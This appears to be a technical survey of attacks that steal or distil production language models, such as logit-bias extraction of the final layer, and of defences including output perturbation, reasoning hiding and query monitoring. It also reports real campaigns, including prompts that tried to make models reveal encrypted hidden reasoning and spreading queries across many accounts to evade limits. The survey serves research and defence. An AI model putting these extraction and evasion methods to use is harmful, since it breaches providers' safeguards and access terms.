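A language model turns a prompt p into a hidden state g(p), a list of h numbers. Its final layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into l logits:

logits = W g(p)

The width h is much smaller than l. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, an open model from Meta, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000. All the logit vectors this model can produce therefore lie in a 4,096-dimensional space.

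Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to recover the final layer of models that OpenAI was selling at the time. Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, and that two prompts return the logits (1, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 1, 4, 5). A third prompt returns (5, 5, 10, 5), which is twice the first vector plus the second. Every further prompt will return some combination of those two vectors, so the attacker learns that h = 2. The attacker can also use the two vectors as the columns of a substitute for W that equals W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G.

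In a real model, rounding errors blur this pattern. The attack therefore collects more than h logit vectors and estimates the width from where their singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend in each direction, drop sharply. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

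No attacker can determine G completely, because a provider could rotate the hidden state throughout the network and rotate W to compensate without changing any output. In the LLaMA example, W has 131 million entries, about 2 per cent of the model's parameters, and G has 17 million.

### Getting logits from a restricted service

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. Some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias, a number that the service adds to the logits of chosen tokens. Customers use this bias to steer the model towards or away from particular words.

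An attacker can use a large bias to push any token into the top five. Suppose the token that is most likely without any bias has a logit of 15, and a rare token has a logit of 3. A bias of 20 raises the rare token's logit to 23, so the service reports a log-probability for it that is 8 higher than the first token's. Subtracting the bias from this difference shows that the rare token's true logit is 12 lower. (The paper's formula for this step has the wrong sign for the bias.) Each query reveals four logits in this way, relative to the first token's.

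OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the widths. The table gives upper limits on the cost in dollars.

| Model | Width | Finding the width | Recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

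After Carlini and colleagues aligned the recovered layer with the real one using the best choice of G, the typical error was below 0.0007 per entry for both ada and babbage. They did not run the full attack on the other three models because they wanted to protect the weights.

### The minimum number of queries per logit

A service can also withhold log-probabilities and return only the most likely token. If it still accepts a logit bias, an attacker can raise the bias on another token until the service returns that token instead. The bias at which the output switches gives the difference between the two tokens' logits. Adjusting the biases of many tokens at once makes this search faster.

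Carlini and colleagues use a counting argument to bound how fast any such search can be. They assume that each logit is equally likely to lie anywhere between −100 and 0, independently of the others. Finding it to within ε then takes log₂(100/ε) bits. If the service accepts a bias on at most 300 tokens, as OpenAI's did, each reply names one of about 300 tokens and carries at most log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least

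log₂(100/ε) / log₂ 300 ≈ 0.81 + 0.12 log₂(1/ε)

queries per logit. This gives 1.53 queries for 6 bits of precision and 3.57 for 23 bits. The table applies the formula to the attacks that use no log-probabilities.

| Attack | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Many tokens, biases chosen to equalise their chances | 18.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

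The best attack is thus within about 25 per cent of the bound. The true minimum is probably lower, because real logits cluster and so carry fewer bits. If they all lay within a range of 25 instead of 100, for example, the attacker would need 2 fewer bits per logit, which is a quarter of a query.

### Restricted and noisy responses

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns, so an attacker needs 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this change makes the attack about ten times as expensive. That would raise the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 to about $80,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a rival company.

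The change did not hide the logits entirely. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's service still let users set a logit bias and see the log-probability of the most likely token. An attacker could find the smallest bias that made another token the most likely and calculate that token's log-probability from it.

An attacker can estimate a token's probability even if the service returns only the top token's log-probability and allows only a bias of 0 or −1. Applying −1 to a token with probability 0.01 frees a little probability for the others and raises the top log-probability by 0.0063. The attacker can calculate the original 0.01 from this change. This method gave only 6.1 bits of precision in the tests, and rounding would make it less precise. If the service rounded its log-probabilities to two decimals, the change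 in the example would appear as either 0 or 0.01, and the attacker would calculate a probability of either 0 or about 0.016.

Removing the logit bias would stop all these attacks, but some customers use it to constrain the model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens. They also consider noise in the logits as a defence. Storing the weights of LLaMA 7B with 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 introduces small errors, but it did not affect the attack's estimate of the width. Adding Gaussian noise directly to the logits made the recovered layer less accurate, but it also made the outputs less useful.

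In that test, repeating a prompt produced the same noise, so repetition would not remove it. But if the noise is independent across tokens and prompts, it spreads over all l dimensions, while the true logits stay in the same h dimensions. Collecting more prompts therefore makes those h dimensions easier to distinguish from the noise, much as fitting a line to many noisy answers makes its slope easier to estimate.

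Another defence adds extra columns to W and appends random numbers to every hidden state, so that the noise looks like part of the model. Carlini and colleagues used it to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden width of 1,024, with little effect on its predictions. The random numbers would have to stay fixed for each prompt, because otherwise an attacker could average repeated answers and detect the false dimensions as they shrink. The defence misleads an attacker about the width but does not hide the real columns' contribution to the logits.

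### Parameter recovery since 2024

Later attacks need less information from the service. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered the complete output layer of a small pretrained model, again up to an unknown matrix G, using only the identities of the returned tokens.

Chen and Gong also use rounding errors to recover information that would be unavailable under exact arithmetic. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so in theory no attacker can learn that constant. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so the rounding error from adding a bias depends on the size of the original logit. They use this error to recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 queries, if the service uses 32-bit arithmetic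 and the attacker knows the range in which the logits lie. If the attacker already has all the relative logits, one exact value determines the rest. Chen and Gong give a condition under which the provider can suppress this leak by subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias.

The layers below the final one remain much harder to recover. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) treats the final layer as the easy case and the layer beneath it as the open problem, because that layer's outputs form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives the first guarantees for recovering softmax attention, the mechanism that lets a language model combine information from different tokens. Its method extends to a single-layer transformer if another algorithm can recover the ordinary ReLU network inside it. Production models have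 dozens of layers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) judged complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters.

A stolen final layer cannot write code or answer questions. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of the theft and left open whether it threatens providers more than distillation does.

### Transforming the logits to hinder distillation

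The richest form of distillation trains the copy, or student, to match the target's probability for every token at every position. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, propose to weaken it by multiplying the logits by a matrix M before the user receives them. Their measure of what a student can learn is the conditional mutual information

I(X; Z | Y)

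where X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token and Z is the logit vector. In words, it is the average number of bits that the logits reveal about the text once the correct token is known. If the service returned only the correct token, the value would be zero.

Because the logits depend on Y only through X, the quantity equals I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y). Fang and colleagues therefore try to keep Z informative about the correct token while making it less informative about the text. They cannot calculate either quantity for a language model, so they train M on a substitute:

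loss = cross-entropy of the correct token + λ · cos(g, g′)

The cross-entropy keeps the service accurate. The vector g is the gradient that a stand-in student would follow when training on the original logits, g′ is the gradient for the transformed logits, and cos(g, g′) is 1 if they point the same way. During training on Llama-3.1-8B with λ = 1, the cosine fell from 1 to about −0.2, an angle of roughly 102 degrees. Maximizing Angular Deviation, one of the classifier defences that failed against the partial Bayes attack, has a similar aim.

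A theorem in the paper shows that multiplying the logits by M never increases I(X; Z | Y). This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which allows the information to stay the same. It does so whenever M is invertible, because the original logits can then be recovered from the transformed ones. To save memory, Fang and colleagues set M to the identity matrix plus a product of two narrow matrices, and such a sum is invertible except in special cases. Any protection therefore comes from misdirecting the student's training, not from removing information. I(X; Z | Y) also measures information about the text, which the attacker already has, rather than about the parameters θ.

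The transformed logits are MW g(p), so the defence is equivalent to serving the same model with MW instead of W as its final layer. An attacker could recover MW as easily as W.

The experiments distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model into smaller models from the same families. The students trained on human-written solutions and the teacher's logits, using one of four distillation methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set, under whichever method worked best.

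| Test | Student | Human solutions only | With original logits | With transformed logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen 3B | 68.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 58.8 | 63.8 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B | 36.5 | 41.2 | 37.7 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3B | 46.9 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | 25.4 | 25.8 | 23.6 |
| MATH | Qwen 3B | 49.4 | 52.6 | 46.6 |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 29.6 |
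| MATH | Qwen 0.5B | 20.8 | 25.8 | 19.8 |

The largest drop that Fang and colleagues highlight is 12 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on GSM8K under one method. An attacker who switched methods, or ignored the logits when they hurt the student's performance, would lose only 5 points. Across the whole table, such an attacker would lose between 0.4 and 5 points. On MATH, the teacher's score fell from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent, so customers would lose about as much as the attacker. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the attacker would lose between 1 and 3 points.

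The defence also protects an output that few services provide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, reconstructing the logits at a single position would take 25,000 queries even at Carlini and colleagues' best rate. An attacker who had already recovered the final layer would need only about h logits, or roughly 1,000 queries for a width of 4,096, and could compute the rest using W. Both methods need far too many queries per position to collect ordinary training data, so attackers collect text instead.

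### Lower bounds on a student's error

Two papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 derive limits on what a student model can learn from a teacher model's perturbed outputs. *Fundamental Limits of Language Model Distillation under Stochastic Output Perturbations* assumes the student approximates the teacher from a finite number of randomised answers. Its lower bound on the student's error depends on the size of the perturbation and the query budget. For some kinds of perturbation, the error stays above a constant unless the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial.

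Independent noise averages out in simple models, so a lasting error in them requires a perturbation that shifts the average answer or completely removes a distinction. Customers also receive the perturbed answers. The abstract covers randomised outputs in general and contains no result specifically for sampled text.

*Un-Distillable LLMs via Entropy-Perturbed Logits* reports that the minimum loss of a student trained on obfuscated logits grows at least quadratically with the strength of the obfuscation. A quadratic rate is natural for small changes. For example, if the teacher gives two tokens equal probability and the service shifts the log-odds by 0.2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution is 0.005. Doubling the shift to 0.4 roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.020. The service's own outputs have this error, and a student that reproduces them perfectly has the same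 error.

In the experiments, the students' losses exceeded the lower bound, as they must if the bound is correct, but this does not show that the students were useless.

Whether a bound on logits extends to text depends on where the service applies the perturbation. If it alters only the logits it displays and samples text from the original ones, each token still comes from the teacher's original distribution. A student can then learn from the text as well as it could without the defence, though at the slower rate that Zhao and Zhu found for sampled labels. If the service samples from the altered logits, the student learns the error, but every customer also receives the altered text.

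### Altering the text itself

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts that cost. It targets reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Fang and colleagues describe how it works. The provider first uses a small proxy student to find the direction v in which changing the student's parameters φ would raise its loss most steeply on a set of held-out examples. For each candidate token t, the method then compares the proxy's log-probabilities on either side of φ:

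[log q(t; φ + ηv) − log q(t; φ − ηv)] / 2η

where q is the proxy's probability and η is a small step. A positive value means that training on t would push the student towards a higher loss. The service adds a multiple of this value to the token's logit and samples as usual. If two words were equally likely and this adds 1 to the logit of the more harmful one, the service will choose that word 73 per cent of the time. ADS-C, discussed in the previous section, adapts the same idea to classifiers.

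DOGe, another 2025 method, changes the model instead of the sampling. It retrains the final layer to make the teacher's predictions differ as much as possible from a proxy student's.

Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, criticise both methods for making traces hard to read. Antidistillation sampling often produces ungrammatical traces, and in one example it repeats a word from the problem mid-sentence. DOGe's traces look more plausible but are hard to follow. Both methods also need a proxy that resembles the attacker's student, although the provider does not know which model the attacker will train. An attacker who notices the damage can also filter the data or change tactics. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

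Hartman and colleagues therefore treat detectability as a constraint. They show that adding noise with an average squared length of σ² to the logits at k positions changes the distribution of the trace by at most

kσ²/2

in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With σ² = 0.01 and k = 10, the limit is 0.05. By a standard inequality, even an attacker who knew both distributions could then tell an altered trace from a clean one at most 58 per cent of the time. Perturbing all the tokens of a 1,000-token trace raises the limit to 5, which rules out almost nothing. So does collecting 100 of the lightly altered traces, because the divergences add up.

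Small noise also rarely changes which token the model picks, as Hartman and colleagues acknowledge. Larger noise produces words that don't fit their neighbours. Hartman and colleagues' method, TraceGuard, avoids this trade-off by disrupting whole sentences. Earlier research found that a few sentences in a trace have an unusually large influence on the final answer. These "thought anchors" mostly announce a plan or express doubt, as in "Wait, I made a mistake". Sentences that carry out a calculation have less influence. TraceGuard finds likely anchors by looking for words that often mark a change of direction. It needs no proxy student or additional training.

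Hartman and colleagues report that students trained on TraceGuard's traces did worse than students trained on clean ones, and that the traces were about as hard to detect as those from antidistillation sampling. The service's answers stay correct because the changes affect only the reasoning. Customers who check the reasoning may still lose useful information, such as sentences that express doubt about a step. An attacker can also discard the traces and train on the answers, just as someone copying a classifier can discard the scores.

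### Hidden reasoning and what it is worth

The large laboratories mostly hide their models' full reasoning instead of altering it. Much of the reported copying in 2026 therefore aimed to extract that reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes one weakness. OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. Some users took the encrypted block from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to reveal its contents. OpenAI has since closed a way to replay other users' blocks and now holds back streamed output that might expose reasoning.

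OpenAI tested its newer protections with automated attackers that adapt to the defence. The attackers' success rate in recovering the reasoning behind an earlier answer fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Their success rate for reasoning in the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

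OpenAI also tested how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy's training data included the exact reasoning, while the other's contained only what customers see, including summaries. OKdiario reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and fell behind with less. Hiding the reasoning seems to slow a copier down, but a copier can still learn a great deal from the visible answers and summaries.

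### Reported campaigns

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges in its February 2026 report to three Chinese laboratories. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted up to August, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for individual companies. The table shows Anthropic's own attributions, and every figure except the period is a minimum.

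| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none reported | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none reported | 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). A fixed instruction in every request made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, and Alibaba then used the responses to train its Qwen models. Moonshot has denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model.

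OpenAI's figures are smaller because they count only attempts to extract hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts.

The defences that the companies name mostly control access. Anthropic lists classifiers that recognise distillation, tools that link coordinated accounts, stricter identity checks and information-sharing with other laboratories. It also says it is developing safeguards that make its outputs less useful for distillation without harming ordinary customers, the same aim as the perturbation methods above. Little public evidence shows how such methods perform in practice. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had tested defences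 on production services less than half as often as attacks.

### Campaigns and experiments compared

Experiments on defences usually test attackers who make far fewer queries. Fang and colleagues trained student models on 7,473 examples from GSM8K or 15,000 from MMLU. Alibaba's reported total is about 10,000 times the size of that MMLU set, and a single peak day would have supplied 200 times as many examples as the set contains. Tang and colleagues tested ModelGuard with 50,000 queries. Only the attacks with artificial images, which used up to 200 million queries, are on the same scale as Alibaba's total.

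The difference matters most for independent noise. In the linear model used earlier, a copy's squared error is inversely proportional to the number of queries. If an attacker made 10,000 times as many queries, the provider would need noise with 100 times the standard deviation to keep the copy equally inaccurate.

Such a query budget is also enough to recover parameters. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's final layer would take fewer than 400 million queries while log-probabilities were available. At 3 million queries a day, 400 million would take about four and a half months. The reported campaigns suggest that rival laboratories prefer to use their queries to copy a model's behaviour.

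Query limits on individual accounts would have done little. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the July attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning averaged about four requests per user over two days. Alibaba's accounts were much busier, with roughly 860 exchanges each on the peak day, but a heavy user of a coding agent might also reach that number.

Some of the traffic came from real customers. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly forwarded about 300,000 of its own users' requests to Claude within ten days, through 5,380 accounts, and that DeepSeek did something similar. GraphRP, MeCo and MISLEADER all rely on attackers' queries looking different from ordinary ones, which forwarded requests do not.

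## What the guarantees assume about the attacker

The earlier bounds and experiments also depend on other assumptions about the attacker, starting with the idea that the noise stays in the answers.

### Repeated and nearly identical queries

Suppose the credit model from the first section adds fresh normal noise with variance 0.01 to every answer. A single answer to the query (1, 0), whose true value is 2.5, is typically off by 0.1. If the attacker sends the query 100 times and averages the answers, the noise variance falls to 0.0001 and the typical error to 0.01. The attacker can do the same for (0, 0) and (0, 1), using 300 queries in total. This estimates each weight with a typical error of about 0.014, compared with 0.14 from one answer to each query.

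The Cramér–Rao bound accounts for an attacker who repeats a query and averages the answers, because each repeat counts as another response. Averaging disproves only the claim that noise on each answer protects the model however many queries the attacker makes.

*CREDIT* found that repeating queries under a fixed budget makes the copy worse, and calls the averaging attack economically impractical. Whether repeats make the copy worse depends on the model. For a linear model, 100 repeats at each of ten well-chosen points give as much information as 1,000 different queries. A flexible model needs more varied queries. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, with two inputs and 10,000 queries, averaging the answers to nearby queries gave a squared error of about 0.001. Using only 100 distinct queries, each repeated 100 times, would raise the error to about 0.01, because most new queries would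 lie far from any old one. But the attacker in that example had no need to repeat queries, because averaging over neighbours had already removed most of the noise.

Large noise can protect a model even when an attacker repeats each query many times. *ADAGE* (2025) describes a defence for graph networks that flips labels or adds normally distributed noise, and reports that it still worked when an attacker sent each query up to 200 times. In attacks on the network's embeddings, the copied model lost around 14 per cent of its accuracy at the highest repetition rate. Averaging 200 answers divides the standard deviation of independent noise by only about 14, but with noise that large, a customer who sends a query once would get a very poor answer.

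*ADAGE* also suggests giving the same query the same noise every time. A provider can do this without storing anything by computing the noise from the query and a secret key. Exact repeats then reveal nothing new, but near-repeats still do, as they did with BDPL's stored labels. For example, the answers to 100 slightly different queries between (1, 0) and (1.001, 0) again average to within about 0.01 of the truth.

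The provider could respond by dividing the input space into cells and using one noise value for each cell. This protects a linear model less well. If (1.02, 0) and (1.07, 0) share a cell, their answers differ by exactly 0.1, and dividing by the distance of 0.05 gives w₁ = 2 with no error. The noise hides only the intercept, which the attacker can estimate by averaging over many cells.

Fixing the noise also makes the defence deterministic, so an attacker can study it offline. Ullah and Khojasteh warn that trained recovery attacks can invert perturbations that are fixed functions of the input. In one such attack, D-DAE, the attacker uses a classifier to guess which defence the provider runs, then trains a generative model to turn perturbed outputs back into clean ones. Chen and colleagues included D-DAE in their tests of QUEEN. Ullah and Khojasteh's own perturbation is harder to invert because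 it depends on a hidden stand-in model, but it leaves the labels unchanged.

### Pooling several accounts

Query limits usually apply to each account, whereas the bounds depend on all the responses an attacker holds. In the ten-weight linear example, a limit of ten queries per account keeps the total squared parameter error at 0.1 or more for an attacker with one account. That minimum falls to 0.001 with 100 accounts and to about 0.000004 with 24,000.

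Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to make pooled answers less valuable without changing what any single account receives. A generative model turns a query q and some random numbers ε into an output G(q, ε). In a language model, the random numbers decide which of the plausible tokens the service picks. Normally every request gets fresh random numbers. Their method, LADS, chooses them as follows:

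1. Assign the query to one of many buckets of queries with similar meaning.
2. Count how many queries this account has sent to that bucket so far.
3. Compute the random seed from the bucket, the count and a secret key.

An account never gets the same seed twice, so its answers follow the model's original distribution and are independent of each other. But the third query about fractions from one account gets the same seed as the third query about fractions from every other account, so if the queries are identical, the answers are too.

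In the simplest version, without queries or buckets, K accounts that each make T requests all receive the same T outputs. The attacker has T independent samples instead of KT, so the standard upper bound on the gap between training error and true error grows by a factor of √K, or about 7 for 50 accounts.

With N buckets, the corresponding bound depends on NT instead of KT, so LADS helps most when the attacker's queries fall into far fewer buckets than there are accounts. The bound is an upper limit on how badly the copy can do, so it does not prove that the copy must do badly. Diao and colleagues reply that bounds of this type are known to be tight up to constants. However, the bucket version has extra terms for differences between queries in a bucket and for uneven bucket sizes. For 250 buckets and a million queries, at 90 per cent confidence, the term for uneven bucket sizes alone exceeds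 half the largest possible loss.

In the image experiment, 50 accounts each made 20,000 requests for pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with four classes to a bucket. The experiment measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two collections of images are more alike. A student trained on independent samples from the larger teacher had an FID of 8.50 relative to real photographs. With all the noise shared and every query in the right bucket, the student's FID was 29.8. With 70 per cent of the noise variance shared and 70 per cent of queries in the right bucket, it was only 9.20.

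For language, a large Qwen model answered mathematics and programming questions, each worded in ten ways. Wordings in the same bucket shared a seed 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent (HumanEval is a programming test).

| Test | Student | Before distillation | Independent sampling | LADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
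| MATH | Llama 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval | Qwen 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students kept between 56 and 81 per cent of the usual gain. The paper's text gives the reductions on GSM8K as 18.6 and 14.4 points, but calculating them from the accuracies gives 10.7 and 13.0.

An attacker can avoid the shared seeds by giving each account its own subject. If one account asks only about fractions and another only about triangles, they never use the same bucket, so their answers are independent. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but say the provider's buckets would be difficult to work out. A rough division by subject might be enough, though, and the weak effect at 70 per cent suggests that the defence works well only if most of the sharing remains. The paper's experiments represent evasion only as random errors in bucket assignment.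 LADS also does nothing against repeated queries from a single account, because it is designed to give each repeat fresh randomness.

The idea does not work for a service that adds noise to numerical answers. If two accounts receive the same noise for different queries, subtracting one answer from the other removes the noise. In the ten-weight example, eleven accounts that shared a noise value could each send one query and together recover every weight exactly.

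### What the attacker already knows

A bound on what the responses reveal does little to limit the quality of the copy if the attacker already knew most of what was needed to make it. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, measured how much of an attack's success comes from prior knowledge. They gave attackers different shares of the target's training inputs, without labels, and let them query the target for the rest.

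An attacker who sent only 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images as queries obtained a copy with 79.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.5 per cent for the target. With half of the images, the copy reached 92.1 per cent. With the same fractions of the training data for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the copies reached 77.9 and 81.9 per cent, compared with 83.6 per cent for the target. Adding queries from other sources raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy by up to 50 per cent when the attacker had only 1 per cent of the images, but by at most 1.4 per cent when the attacker had half.

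Attackers with enough suitable images learned about as well, and no faster, from the target's full probabilities as from its labels alone or the true labels. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target then serves only as a "labeling oracle", and that the attacker could often buy the labels elsewhere. At Amazon's price of 4 cents an image, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,400. An attack that sends 20 million artificial images is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At Google's 2016 minimum price, those queries would have cost $10,000. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents a query without exceeding $2,400, but the copy would be much less accurate than the original.

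Shafran and colleagues also modified the target to give false but consistent answers to unfamiliar queries, much as Adaptive Misinformation does. Extra queries then did not help attackers with little suitable data, and sometimes made their results worse. The effect was weaker for text, where ordinary Wikipedia sentences resemble the training data. Attackers who could recognise relevant inputs could avoid the false answers. Shafran and colleagues argue that no defence can truly stop an attacker who samples only from the customers' distribution, unless it damages the customers' answers.

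An attacker may also know part of the model in advance. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that a provider may have built its model on a public one that the attacker can download. Suppose a provider takes a public image network with 11 million parameters and trains only a new final layer, which turns 512 features into probabilities for ten classes. The attacker can compute the features for any image, so only the final layer's 5,130 parameters are secret. If the service returns exact probabilities, 513 suitable images are enough to reproduce it. A noise level chosen on the assumption that all 11 million parameters are unknown may therefore be far too low.

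The "labelling oracle" argument is less reassuring for providers of language models, because the labels a distiller wants are worked solutions and finished programs, which would cost far more than 4 cents each to buy from people.

### Choosing informative queries

Several of the earlier guarantees assume that attackers draw their queries at random from the customers' distribution. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* shows how much this assumption can matter by treating extraction as active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. To locate a secret threshold to within an error ε, a learner given random examples needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, or roughly 1,000 for an error of 0.001. A learner that halves the interval with each query, as in the earlier threshold example, needs only 10. Any active-learning method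 that constructs its own examples is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries.

Attackers can choose well even from a fixed collection of public data. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, designed an attack that aims to maximise the mutual information between the predictions of the copy and the target. It needs only labels and starts with a small random set of queries to train a first copy. In each later round, it narrows down the remaining public data in three steps:

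1. Keep the inputs for which the copy's prediction is most uncertain.
2. From these, choose a varied subset, by grouping inputs according to how the copy's uncertainty changes around them.
3. From that subset, send the inputs closest to earlier queries on which the copy and the target disagreed most.

The first step follows the principle that a label carries more bits when the attacker cannot predict it. The table compares Marich with the best of five other selection methods, including random choice, at the same number of queries. Accuracies are in per cent.

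| Target and its task | Queries drawn from | Number | Target | Best other method | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.8 | 52.6 | 74.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 91.8 | 40.7 | 56.1 |
| BERT, BBC news topics | Other news articles | 1,070 | 98.7 | 76.4 | 87.0 |

The experiments support the method better than the theory does. The paper bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and copy by their average loss minus the copy's entropy, but the exact formula subtracts the target's entropy. For a service with fixed labels, the target's entropy is zero, so the stated bound fails whenever the copy is uncertain.

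Karmakar and Basu also attacked models protected by differential privacy. Using it to train the target model reduced the copy's accuracy by only 2 to 7 per cent, even at the strict setting ε = 0.2. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' point that privacy for training data doesn't prevent extraction. Adding Laplace noise to the responses made the copy substantially worse at ε = 0.25 but only slightly worse at ε = 2. For a yes-or-no label, local differential privacy at ε = 0.25 would mean flipping 44 per cent of the answers.

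A cap on the Fisher information in each response covers such an attacker only if the cap holds for the most informative query, as in the earlier example with queries of different lengths.

### Telling attackers from customers

Many providers monitor queries to detect attackers. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether any such system could be proven secure. These observational defences analyse the distribution of a client's queries. A defence is complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse-engineering the model.

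A defence with both properties could be provably secure if the model were hard to learn from ordinary queries. For example, suppose the secret is a subset of the model's 1,000 input bits, and the model reports whether the number of 1s in that subset is odd, with a random error in 10 per cent of answers. An attacker who sends every input with a single 1, repeating each 21 times, can almost certainly find the whole subset with 21,000 queries. But if customers send random inputs and the defence blocks everything that doesn't look random, the attacker has to find the subset from random inputs, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a subset of this size.

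The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can learn the model from random examples. The answers may contain all the information needed to identify the model, as long as nobody can extract it in time. A Fisher-information or counting bound holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it usually requires noisy or coarse answers, while a hardness assumption like this one could protect accurate answers.

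Karchmer's main result limits this approach for models that a decision tree of moderate (polynomial) size can compute. Unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false, no efficient observational defence for these models can be sound while also satisfying a basic form of completeness. The assumption, Learning Parity with Noise, is that the problem in the example is hard when the inputs are random. The version used here assumes that the problem is hard even for attackers with very large, but less than exponential, computing time.

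The proof uses an attack called covert learning. No efficient observer can tell the attacker's queries from a benign client's, but the attacker can learn things from the answers that ordinary random queries would not have revealed efficiently. The attacker is hidden by the same kind of computational hardness that might have protected the model. The attacker does not need to know the details of the defence and can fix all the queries in advance.

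The theorem rules out a general proof that a provider can stop extraction by examining queries alone, at least for services that include decision trees. It concerns worst cases as the trees grow, so it doesn't show that monitoring fails against today's distillers, who may make mistakes that covert learning would avoid. It also doesn't apply to defences that perturb every client's answers equally.

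### Charging for leakage

A provider who cannot identify attackers could instead require more computation from users for answers that reveal more. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a service that sends the user a puzzle before releasing a prediction. The user must find a string that makes the output of a hash function start with a given number of zero bits. Finding one takes 2ᵏ attempts on average for k zeros, so each additional zero doubles the expected work. Checking it takes only one hash computation.

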